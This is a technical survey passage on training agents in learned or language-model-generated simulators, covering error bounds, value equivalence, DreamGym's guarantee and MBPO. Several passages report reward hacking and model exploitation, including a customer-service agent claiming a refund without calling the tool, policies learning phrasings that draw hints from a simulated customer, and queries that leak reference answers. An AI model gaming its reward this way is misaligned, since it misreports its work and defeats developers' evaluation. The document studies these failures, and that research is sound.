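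Whether the generator ranks the actions correctly is therefore a better test of harm than the size of its error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a formal theory on the same criterion, applied to whole policies. The loss from a reversal equals the amount by which the generator overvalues the chosen policy, plus the amount by which it undervalues the best one, minus the margin by which it prefers the chosen policy. Here the loss is 2.97 + 0 − 1.51 = 1.46. This means the loss can never exceed twice the largest value error, as Lobel and Parr point out.

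Errors that affect all actions equally cancel out. If a generous rater adds 0.5 to every reward in the push example, every value rises by 5, the most the lemma allows for a reward error of that size, and the app's choice stays the same. This holds only where the policy cannot change how long the task lasts. If it can, a bonus for every step rewards it for prolonging the task. The rater would do harm by being more generous to one action than to another. The smoking app's generator, which seemed to overestimate the effect of a coach's message, may have made this kind of error. Even so, the error may change little, because the policy computed from the trial's data already sends feedback in most states.

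The direction of an error also matters. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which studies how to keep a policy's safety costs under a limit, finds that a gap between simulator and reality raises the amount of real data needed only when the simulator is optimistic. But pessimism can reduce reward. If pushing were really as safe as leaving users alone and the generator put the risk at 0.3, the app would never push and would forgo 1.51 in reward.

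*PrimeSim* (2026) compares two generators' estimates of the success rates of eight robot-control policies with reference rates from a conventional simulator, which range from 29.3% to 85.0%. The paper's own generator misses these rates by 2.8 percentage points on average and ranks all eight policies correctly. The other generator misses by 8.3 points on average and gets several out of order. Its errors are largest for the best policies. It underestimates the three that succeed 79%, 82% and 85% of the time by 12.0 to 18.3 points, giving them 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, so the best policy ranks last of the three. A developer using these estimates to choose among the three would pick the 82% policy and lose three percentage points of success, much less than the errors in the estimates.

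### Wrong predictions with the right values

Some errors cannot reverse a decision because they leave every relevant value unchanged. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. It starts with a chosen set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to these sets if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the same in both models for every policy and every function in the sets.

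Suppose a disengaged user could either mute the app or ignore it. Both kinds of user produce no reward and re-engage with probability 0.2, so they have the same value. If real users only ever ignore the app but the generator has them mute it, the generator assigns 0.3 of the probability to the wrong state when the app pushes an engaged user. This transition error is larger than the original 0.2, but all the values are still correct. If the developer then adds a reward for getting people to unmute the app, the two kinds of user differ in value and the same generator becomes misleading.

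Equivalence can require much less than accuracy. The smoking app has 12 states and two actions, so its transition function contains 264 free numbers, 11 for each of the 24 combinations of state and action. To be equivalent for one value function and all policies, a generator with correct rewards has to match only 24 numbers, the average next-state value for each combination. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. A developer who wants to reuse one generator for many tasks therefore needs nearly full accuracy. Even for one task, the relevant value function is unknown at the start and changes as the policy improves.

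The usual way of fitting a generator ignores how its errors affect decisions. Grimm and colleagues show that choosing the model under which the observed transitions are most probable can miss an equivalent model even when one is available. Fine-tuning a language model to predict the next observation has this problem, because it penalizes errors on advertisements and order buttons alike. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes from the tight bound that, since sharper analysis cannot improve the guarantee much, the improvement has to come from what the simulator learns to predict correctly.

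Experiments with language models show that a more accurate generator can be less useful, at least when an agent uses it to plan. In *How To Train Your World Model*, more accurate generators mostly brought higher rewards, but a word game about exposing an impostor was an exception. On a scale where perfect predictions earn 1, an agent running on Llama3-8B earned 0.17 without a generator and −0.10 with a generator that had only a few examples in its prompt. A judge model rated a fine-tuned generator's predictions higher, at 3.54 out of 10 compared with 2.70, but the agent's reward fell to −0.52.

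### DreamGym's guarantee

The lemma has also become part of the case for training agents on synthetic experience. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, the paper that introduced DreamGym, use it to prove that an improvement in the generator can carry over to the real environment. Let J be a policy's expected value from the start of a task in the real environment, π the old policy and π′ the policy after one update. Their Theorem 1 is

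J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 4γV_max δ/(1 − γ)² − 2 [ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

G is the generator's estimate of the gain, which adds up how much better the new policy's actions are than the old policy's in the states the old policy visits. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the theorem subtracts a trust-region penalty. This penalty grows with δ, a limit on how far one update may change the action probabilities in any state. V_max is the highest possible value. The last term is the model error, which is doubled because the generator's estimates may be wrong for both policies. If G exceeds the sum of the two penalties, the new policy is better than the old one in the real environment.

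In the push example, the generator makes each push look 0.2 better than leaving the user alone. Over 7.57 discounted visits to the engaged state, that gives a G of 1.51. The bound on the value error in Chen and colleagues' version of the lemma has an extra factor of 2, so it comes to 43.2, and the theorem subtracts twice that, 86.4. Even before the trust-region penalty, which weakens the guarantee further, the theorem guarantees only that switching from never pushing to always pushing will lower the real value by no more than 84.9, in an app where no value exceeds 12. The real change of −1.46 is within that limit, but the limit is too loose to show that the predicted gain is really a loss.

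The extra factor of two comes from a step that allows values between −12 and 12. Rewards in the theorem are never negative, so the factor can be removed. This halves the bound to 21.6, which is still too high to be informative.

The guarantee would be hard to satisfy with other numbers too. No policy can gain more than V_max inside the generator, so with the published constants the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if ε_P is below (1 − γ)/(4γ). This limit is 2.8% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.25% at 0.99. Small updates make an improvement harder to guarantee, because the gain shrinks with the size of the update but the model-error term does not. The trust-region penalty is also severe by itself. For a policy that pushes half the time, the gain exceeds this penalty only if the update raises the share of pushes by less than 0.02 percentage points.

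Chen and colleagues write that both errors can be made very small in practice, even with little training data. They evaluated the generator by having GPT-4o rate 100 trajectories for qualities such as consistency and hallucination, but these ratings do not measure either error. They also read the theorem as showing that a generator needs accurate rewards and consistent transitions and does not have to reproduce the environment faithfully. But the theorem's transition error is a total variation distance, which is a strict measure of faithfulness. If a click always leads to one page and the generator always writes a slightly different one, the transition error for that click is 1, unless the state description omits the difference. DreamGym's text descriptions help by omitting irrelevant page elements, but ε_P is the largest error over all states and actions, so one such click makes it 1. In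 the software tests described earlier, language models got most state-changing calls wrong. DreamGym's agents did improve in real environments, so the theorem's weakness is not evidence against the method, but the evidence for the method has to come from those experiments.

A worst-case error is also nearly impossible to measure from limited data. If nobody has tried an action in some state, real data put no limit on the error there. Where people can try every action in every state, Jamieson shows that the standard method for estimating all the transition probabilities accurately needs a number of samples per state and action that grows with the number of states. Finding a good policy doesn't require this. Even one probability can take many cases to estimate. Technicians in the real attempt behind Ahmed and Khalil's simulation missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, and the researchers calculate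 that estimating that rate to within 0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 such attempts.

Testing which action is better can take far less real data than checking whether the model meets the theorem's error bound. In the push example, if everything else is known, the developer only has to find out whether the real risk is above or below 0.18. If the true risk is 0.3, about 60 real pushes to engaged users would usually give a 95% interval that excludes 0.18. Even without a trust-region penalty, the theorem would guarantee a gain of 1.51 only if the transition error were below 0.0035. Checking that for this one action in this one state would take about 66,000 pushes.

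## Why training seeks out the generator's mistakes

The push example had two policies and one wrong prediction. Real training compares a huge number of actions and shifts the policy towards those with the highest estimates. An action can have a high estimate because it is good or because the generator overestimates it, and nothing in the generated data distinguishes the two cases. The result is model exploitation, where the policy scores well in the generator because it chooses actions the generator overestimates.

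### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose every action in some state is truly worth 0. The generator's estimate for each action contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no single action's estimate is too high on average. The highest estimate is too high on average, because choosing it means choosing the largest error. With two actions and errors X and Y, the larger error is

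(X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first part averages 0. X − Y has a standard deviation of √2, so |X − Y| averages 2/√π, or 1.13, and half of that is 0.56. The overestimate grows with more actions.

If all actions really are equally good, the policy loses nothing by choosing an overrated one. The harm starts when there is a better action to miss. Add one action that is truly worth 1 and that the generator estimates exactly right:

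| Actions truly worth 0 | Average overestimate of the best-looking one | Chance that it beats the action worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.9% |

Giving the policy more actions to choose from therefore makes it worse, even though the generator is no less accurate about any of them. A language-model policy has an enormous number of possible actions because it writes them as text.

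A generator's errors are rarely independent. If it overrates one message to a smoker, it will probably overrate a reworded version too. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Errors also differ in size, which makes the problem worse. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for ten familiar actions and 2 for ten unfamiliar ones, the highest estimate belongs to an unfamiliar action more than 99% of the time. For this reason, some training methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

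If the errors are model bias, generating more samples leaves the same actions overrated.

### How the overestimate spreads

Many algorithms estimate a state's value from the estimated values of the states that follow it, a practice called bootstrapping. Value iteration does this with

V̂(s) = max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′)]

The maximum selects overestimates at s′, and the update passes them back to s, where another maximum adds more. For example, suppose no action in a task ever earns a real reward. Each state has ten actions that all lead to the same next state, and each generated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last state's estimated value averages 1.54. The state before it gets 1.54 + 0.9 × 1.54 = 2.92, and the one before that gets 4.17. In a long task the estimate approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4,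 although the true value is 0 and the generated rewards are right on average. An early action can therefore have a high estimated value just because it leads to states with many overrated actions.

Developers often train language-model policies without bootstrapping. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and the update makes the actions in the above-average attempts more probable. Overestimates don't pass back from state to state, but an overrated attempt can still count as above average. Random errors favour different behaviour at each update and mostly cancel over many updates, but a systematic error favours the same behaviour every time.

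Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, train agents for data-science competitions, with a language model predicting the score that each solution would get. They prove a bound on the shortfall from the best achievable score that separates the effects of noise and bias. The first of its three parts shrinks as training continues, and the second comes from noise and shrinks if each update is smaller. The third grows with the square of the largest bias in any predicted score, and neither longer training nor smaller updates reduce it.

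They interpret the third part as a cap on the achievable score, but the theorem only gives an upper bound on the shortfall, which may not occur at all. For example, a large bias would cancel out if it were the same for every solution. In their experiments, biased scores were still useful. On competitions held out from training, the smaller agent's average leaderboard percentile rose from 7.3 to 12.9 with predicted scores alone and to 15.2 with real ones. The larger agent's rose from 9.6 to 16.1 with predicted scores and to 18.8 with real ones. Training on predicted scores took less than a third as much computing time as training on real ones.

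### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies. Let J be a policy's value in the real environment and Ĵ its value in the generator, with the same rewards in both. The generator is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In the push example, π is never pushing and π′ is always pushing.

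The main theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, a generator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does. The only exception is the trivial case where either the generator or the environment gives every policy the same value.

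The theorem rules out a generator whose only errors are ties, meaning that it sometimes scores two policies equally when one is really better but never ranks the worse one higher. This is a stronger result than the obvious point that a generator that ranks policies differently must be wrong somewhere, since errors of that kind would be harmless.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the value in the generator and lowers it in reality, then the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. In the push example, going from no pushes to pushing engaged users 1% of the time raises the predicted value by 0.015 and lowers the real one by 0.022. Otherwise, the two values rise and fall together for every small change. The paper shows that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. For such functions, agreement in one small region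 forces agreement everywhere, so the generator ranks every policy correctly.

The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best value also contains an open subset. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

The definition follows the definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues. They kept the transitions fixed, compared the true reward function with a proxy, and proved the same impossibility for large policy sets. Their proof relies on value being a linear function of the reward. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the newer paper needed a different argument, which also yields the older theorem as a special case. The newer paper also shows that whenever wrong transitions reverse the ranking of two policies, some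 wrong reward function would reverse the same ranking in the real environment. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on the action and each policy always takes the same action, a wrong reward can change a policy's value but wrong transitions cannot.

The two theories also differ for finite sets of policies, such as eight finished policies from which a developer will pick one. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set always allows some harmless proxy reward, meaning one that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but reverses no pair. The newer paper adds a technical condition missing from their theorem. Transitions have no such guarantee, as a counterexample with two states and three policies shows. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and another earns 0, whatever the transitions are. The third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so it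 always comes second. Every generator therefore ranks the three policies correctly, which is the only reason that no harmless generator with a different ranking exists. This example shows no exploitation, although the paper describes exploitation as persisting in finite sets. For a finite set, the developer has to test whether the generator reverses any pair.

### How large a reversal can be

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a weaker property. A generator is ε-exploitable if two policies differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε the other way round in the generator. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest transition error of ε_P, the tight version of the simulation lemma rules this out whenever the effective horizon is at most

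H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/ε_P)] / 2

The paper calls H the safe horizon. If the developer tolerates reversals worth one step's full reward, ε is 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√ε_P. A transition error of 0.2, as in the push example, gives a safe horizon of 3.2 steps, but that app's horizon is 10. The reversal in that example, 1.46, exceeds the tolerance, since the highest reward for one step is 1.2. A safe horizon of 10 steps would require a transition error below 0.012, and one of 100 steps would require an error below about 0.0001.

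Horizons longer than the formula's limit are not safe in general, but the formula is pessimistic for most generators. In two exploitable examples from the paper, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The theorem assumes that the rewards are correct, so it gives no guarantee when a language model supplies them.

The theorem about large policy sets puts no lower limit on the loss. The two policies whose ranking is reversed may be almost identical and differ only trivially in value. The theorem also does not involve a training algorithm. Training starts from one policy and makes a limited number of updates, so it may never come near a harmful reversal. In the push example, training would come near one because every small increase in pushing looks like an improvement.

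The theorem may not apply to a language-model policy. Such a policy has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations, so it can't adjust its behaviour in each state separately, and the set of policies it can represent need not contain an open subset. The first half of the proof still works. If an available parameter change raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, there is a reversal.

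### When one model writes the outcome and the score

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the environment. The model generates the result of every tool call, then reviews the whole interaction and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If it is wrong about whether an action works, it can generate a false success and then give it a reward of 1.

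Suppose a shortcut never works in reality, but the generator writes a false success for 10% of attempts. A scorer with independent evidence might accept a tenth of these, so 1% of attempts earn a reward. A scorer that shares the generator's error might accept nine tenths, so 9% do. A method that really works 5% of the time, and that the generator predicts correctly, earns more reward than the shortcut with the first scorer but less with the second.

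The selection effect is also stronger when errors are correlated. Suppose a value estimate contains one error from the reward and one from the next state, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 if they are independent and 2 if they are always equal. The highest-rated of 100 worthless actions is then overrated by an average of 3.5 with independent errors and 5.0 with equal ones.

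Scoring with a different model doesn't help if that model sees only the generated outcome. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot-control policies in a simulator that generates video, with a separate image classifier supplying the reward. In one example, the video shows the robot grasping an object that the real robot fails to grasp. Even a perfect classifier would reward that attempt, because the frames show a success.

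*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this kind of error by having people judge generated videos of 240 robot action sequences from four policies, then comparing their verdicts with the results in a conventional simulator. For the baseline generators, the fitted line gives a policy with a 10% success rate in the simulator a score of 18% on the videos, and one with an 80% success rate a score of 82%. The worst policies gain the most because the videos tend to show failed grasps as successful. This narrows the measured gap between bad and good policies, which training relies on.

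A scorer can also be wrong about a correctly predicted outcome. The policy can then raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the information lost when an evaluator reduces a complicated goal to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and the fabricated one is easier to produce. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that when a language model is the judge, the policy inherits its blind spots.

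A generated environment adds another route, because the policy's words become part of the generator's prompt. A customer-service agent could write that it has issued a refund without calling the refund tool. A real database would be unchanged, but a language model might respond as if the refund had gone through and then count the task as complete.

The generator may also be given the answer that the policy is supposed to find. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the model that simulates web searches has the reference answer while it writes the results. A policy could learn queries that make the answer appear in the results, and so be rewarded for a correct answer without learning to search. In one published example, the model's reasoning identifies a query as unrelated to the answer and the results leave the answer out, but one example doesn't show how often the model succeeds in withholding it.

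Despite these risks, policies improved when trained with o4-mini in both roles. On airline and retail customer-service tasks with a real database, success rose from 49.3% to 51.0% for one policy and from 40.1% to 42.8% for another. On office tasks, it rose from 42.6% to 49.6%. Training lasted only 64 steps, so these results don't show the effect of longer training.

### Policies that learned a generator's mistakes

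The clearest measurements come from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the way a small language model is built and trained. Testing a proposal means training that model from scratch, so GPT-6 Sol predicts the gain instead, with 100 real results in its prompt. The predicted gain, rescaled and limited to between −6 and 6, is the main part of the reward. At several points during training, the researchers carried out four of the policy's proposals in each of 60 new situations and compared the real gains with the predictions:

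| Training step | Proposals placed on the correct side of the group average | Proposals predicted above average that were really below it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78% | 18% |
| 64 | 52% | 46% |
| 128 | 43% | 55% |

Predicted rewards diverged from the real ones after step 64 and were about 2.0 too high by step 96. GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals for the same situation 72% of the time at step 16, but only 37% of the time at step 128, which is worse than chance.

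In one example, the policy could propose changing how much text a model called NanoChat processed before each update. None of the 100 real results covered this change. GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but the real reward was about −1.46. The change made up about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals at the start of training and 79% by step 64.

Part of the decline in accuracy would have happened without exploitation, because training changes the proposals and makes the original 100 results less relevant to them. A second policy's generator received new real results during training. When GPT-6 Sol scored that policy's proposals using only the original 100 results, it picked the better of two 44% of the time at step 128, compared with 37% for the first policy. This suggests that most of the fall from 72% to 37% comes from the change in proposals, and that training against the generator's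 mistakes adds a smaller part. The comparison is rough because the two policies made different proposals.

Training still improved the policy's proposals despite these mistakes. Before training, the proposals made the small model worse by an average of 7.94 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well it predicts text. After training, proposals from a variant with 200 fixed results in the prompt produced an average real gain of 14.76 thousandths.

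Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *LOGIGEN*, when only the next state came from a language model. They trained a customer-service agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, while a program set the reward by checking the final database. The simulated customer's temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made its replies very predictable, and 1 in the other. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer it peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The other agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

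The researchers think the first agent had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the agent had merely become used to one style of customer. The customer played by GPT-4.1 is also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with real people.

In both studies, the training reward did not reveal the problem. Reporting only a policy's best result can also hide it. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained robot policies in seven learned simulators, and all the policies beat the starting policy when tested in a conventional simulator. Each reported score is the highest the policy reached during training, so the scores would not show a later decline like the one in the retail tasks.

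## Long rollouts and states the generator does not know

A policy can also encounter a generator's mistakes without favouring them, because a rollout is long or reaches states the generator does not know. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so one mistake can cause others. This compounding error occurs even if the policy never changes. Coverage shift occurs when an improving policy visits states that are absent from the data or knowledge behind the generator, and it can make even the first prediction wrong.

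Shorter rollouts reduce compounding error, but they don't improve the generator's predictions in states missing from its training data. To tell the two problems apart, a developer can have the generator predict single steps from real states that the new policy has reached. If accuracy is lower there than on the old data, the cause is poor coverage of those states, because a single-step prediction from a real state doesn't depend on earlier predictions.

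### How errors accumulate

If a generator gets each step correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then all n steps are correct with probability 0.95ⁿ. About 60% of rollouts are free of errors after 10 steps, and about 21% after 30.

Errors are rarely independent, so the true share of error-free rollouts can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose the generator is always right on half of the tasks and 90% accurate per step on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but 52% of 30-step rollouts contain no error. If instead it is wrong only about the checkout page of an online shop, which comes up once in every 20 steps, its average accuracy is again 95%. But every 20-step purchase then contains an error, while the formula gives 36% without one.

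The formula also ignores what happens after a mistake. Some mistakes disappear when the policy opens a page that doesn't depend on the previous one, but others persist, like the hidden value that Grok 4.6 miscalculated. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* reports how often two kinds of text generator passed checks on the state. One passed 96.8% of checks in the first five steps and 91.7% after step 25, while the other's pass rate fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. The failure rate more than doubled for both, so assuming a constant error rate would be too optimistic. But if every early failure had left the state permanently wrong, fewer than half of the checks would have passed by step 25.

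*From Word to World* compares one-step accuracy with the success of whole rollouts, using a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model as the generator. The consistency ratio is the replay ratio described earlier, calculated here for seven agents together. A value near 1 means that actions chosen in the generator, when replayed in the real environment, succeed about as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

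| Environment | One-step accuracy | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.87% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.60% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.60% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.05% | 0.67 |

With 70.6% accuracy per step, only 3% of ten-step rollouts in TextWorld should be free of errors, yet most of the actions worked. This is largely because the accuracy test requires identical text, and TextWorld can describe one state in several ways. WebShop has higher one-step accuracy but a much lower ratio, which the researchers attribute mainly to its open-ended and varied search results.

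### States missing from the data

The same experiment gives some evidence of coverage shift. The generators' training data came from GPT-4o acting as the agent. A weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, solved 97% of the TextWorld tasks in the real game. It solved 100% in one fine-tuned generator and 92% in another, but when its actions from those runs were replayed in the real game, they succeeded only 69% and 58% of the time. GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded 97% and 90% of the time. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini tried actions that GPT-4o seldom took, and the generators wrongly predicted that they would work. GPT-5's actions succeeded at least 95% of the time, so using a different agent doesn't always cause this problem.

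*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how such gaps arise. An agent has to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze, and the recorded data contain no collisions with walls. A model trained on these data has not been shown that walls stop the agent, so even a one-step prediction may take a shortcut straight through a wall.

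One remedy is to run the model backwards. It starts from a recorded state and predicts which earlier state and action could have led there, so every imagined path ends in a state the data cover. The imagined starting point may still be wrong, but the path can't lead the policy towards an unknown state that the model overvalues. This method was the best or close to the best on 16 of 24 control tasks. A simpler precaution is to record failures as well as successes, as *From Word to World* did.

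*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes the ordinary compounding of errors from predictions of impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point. Impossible predictions are most common in states that the training data cover poorly. A developer who prompts a language model usually can't inspect its training data, so the gaps are harder to find in advance.

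### Short rollouts from real states

Dyna, Sutton's early method, practised on single hypothetical steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, it learned a maze in 62,000 real steps, while Q-learning, which uses only real steps, needed 531,000. Dyna did about six times as much computation. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, extended the idea to neural networks and to rollouts of several steps. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats the following loop:

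1. Fit seven neural networks to all the real samples so far. Each predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and store the sample.
3. Pick 400 stored states and let the current policy take k steps from each in the model, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the resulting samples. In practice, programs often mix in some real ones.

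Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times before the networks are fitted again. Each rollout starts from a stored real state, so it can begin halfway through a task without the model having to predict the earlier steps. However, the stored states come from older policies, so the current policy trains partly on states it would no longer reach.

The choice of k balances this dependence on old data against model error. Let δ be the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε be the model's average transition error in the states that the current policy visits, taken at the worst time step. J is the policy's real value and J_branch is its estimated value from branched rollouts. With two of its terms combined, the bound that Janner and colleagues prove is

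J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2R_max [γᵏδ/(1 − γ)² + kε/(1 − γ)]

The δ term is the cost of relying on old data, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The ε term is the cost of model error, and it grows with every predicted step. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the δ term by γᵏδ/(1 − γ) and raises the ε term by ε/(1 − γ), so the extra step improves the bound only if

γᵏδ > ε

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy change of 0.1, the best rollout length is 22 steps if the model error is 0.01, seven if it is 0.05, and one if it is 0.09. If the error is 0.1 or more, the bound is tightest when the model is not used at all. In most of these cases, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. In the seven-step case, for example, the penalty is 16.6 times the highest reward, but no policy can be worth more than 10 times that reward.

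Another difficulty is that the developer can measure the model's error only on data from the old policy. If nothing is known about how well the model generalizes, the proof must assume an error of up to ε + 2δ under the new policy, where ε is now the error on the old data. That always exceeds γᵏδ, so under this version of the bound the best rollout length is zero, however accurate the model is on the old data. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error grows as the policy changes. It grew more slowly for models trained on more data, and when the error under the new policy is low enough, the best rollout length under the bound is above zero.

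In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free algorithm it uses to update its policy, did after 3 million. With a one-legged robot, the best results came from lengthening the rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Predicted returns tended to be lower than real ones, so the policies showed little sign of exploiting the model. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed schedule of rollout lengths with rollouts that stop where the model's predictions become too uncertain.

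Branching suits text generators because they can continue from any recorded history placed in their prompt, whereas a live website often can't return to an earlier state. But a short rollout usually ends before the task does, and in many text tasks the only reward comes at the end. MBPO accounts for rewards after the rollout stops with a learned estimate of the last state's value. Language-model policies trained without this bootstrapping need complete rollouts, which give the generator's errors more steps to compound.

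### A language model as the forecaster

*Zero-Shot Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Large Language Models* (Benechehab, Attia El Hili and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3 models to predict the movements of simulated robots, without changing the models' parameters. The state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. To forecast one number, a program rescales that number's past values and writes them into the prompt as digits, so that 0.2513, 5.2387 and 9.7889 become "150, 516, 850". Llama 3 has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next token give a forecast of the next value.

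Forecasting each number separately misses how the numbers are related, such as how a thigh's movement relates to a foot's. The full method, Disentangled In-Context Learning (DICL), first uses principal component analysis to turn the list into uncorrelated combinations. The language model forecasts each combination, and the program converts the results back. On seven robot datasets, the best version of DICL had an average squared error of 3.59, compared with 3.75 for the best version without the conversion and 4.06 for a small neural network, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

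The researchers then used forecasts to train SAC, which can learn from samples that earlier policies collected and stored in a replay buffer. At intervals, the language model forecasts the next state at every step of a recorded trajectory, using the real states up to that step. Each synthetic sample combines the real state, a new action drawn from the policy, the recorded reward and the forecast next state. These samples go into a second buffer. For every 100 real samples in a training batch, the program adds about 5, 10 or 25 synthetic ones.

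In these synthetic samples, the forecast doesn't depend on the new action, and the recorded reward belongs to the original action. The samples therefore carry no information about which action is better in a given state, though they may help SAC estimate the state's value.

Benechehab and colleagues extend the MBPO analysis to rollouts with many branches and prove that

|J(π) − J_LLM(π)| ≤ 2R_max γᵀk²pε/(1 − γ)

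J_LLM is the policy's value when some steps come from the language model. T is the minimum number of real steps in the prompt, p is the probability that a step starts a generated branch, and k is the branch's length. The proof assumes that branches start independently, that rewards are bounded, and that the average transition error never exceeds ε when the context has at least T steps. Theoretical work on learning from examples in a prompt suggests that a longer context reduces ε, roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

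In the experiments, both T and k were 1, so forecasts made with almost no context entered the buffer, although the researchers had found that the model needs about 70 steps to pick up a robot's pattern of movement. The simulators are also deterministic, so the transition error is 1 unless a forecast is exactly right. With an error of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a p of 0.05, the bound is 9.9 times the highest reward, or about a tenth of the highest possible value. The bound is that low only because few steps are generated, and it would be the same even if the forecasts were useless.

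Adding the forecasts moderately improved performance early in training on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. Results on the one-legged robot were noisy. Performance fell as the share of synthetic samples rose, especially for the two-legged robot. The training runs used the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and the version without principal component analysis, so they don't test the full method. SAC also updated its policy less often than usual, once every 1,000 steps in the two robot tasks. It did slightly better with its default setting on the pendulum and the one-legged robot, so part of the advantage on those tasks may come from the baseline's less frequent updates.

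### When model rollouts make learning worse

The original MBPO results came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of control tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) reproduces the good results on six Gym tasks, then tests MBPO on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. MBPO generally learned more slowly than SAC there, and on six tasks (seven in the paper's later count) it never improved on a random policy. A second Dyna-style method, Aligned Latent Models, failed in a similar way.

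All the MBPO rollouts were one step long, so compounding error can't explain the failures. Coverage shift isn't the main cause either, since the model was inaccurate even on its own training data. Its error stayed above 25% of the size of the correct answer on the failed tasks, and above 100% on those with a one-legged robot, while in Gym it was well below 25%. Raising the share of synthetic data lowered returns, and on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a little synthetic data lowered them severely. None of the 174 alternative settings, tested in 441 runs, consistently improved performance.

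The researchers also replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every prediction was correct. The policy then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC in four of the six tasks tested, so something in the training procedure also contributed to the failure. DreamerV3 also learns from imagined rollouts and does very well on the same suite, so the failure doesn't extend to all such methods.

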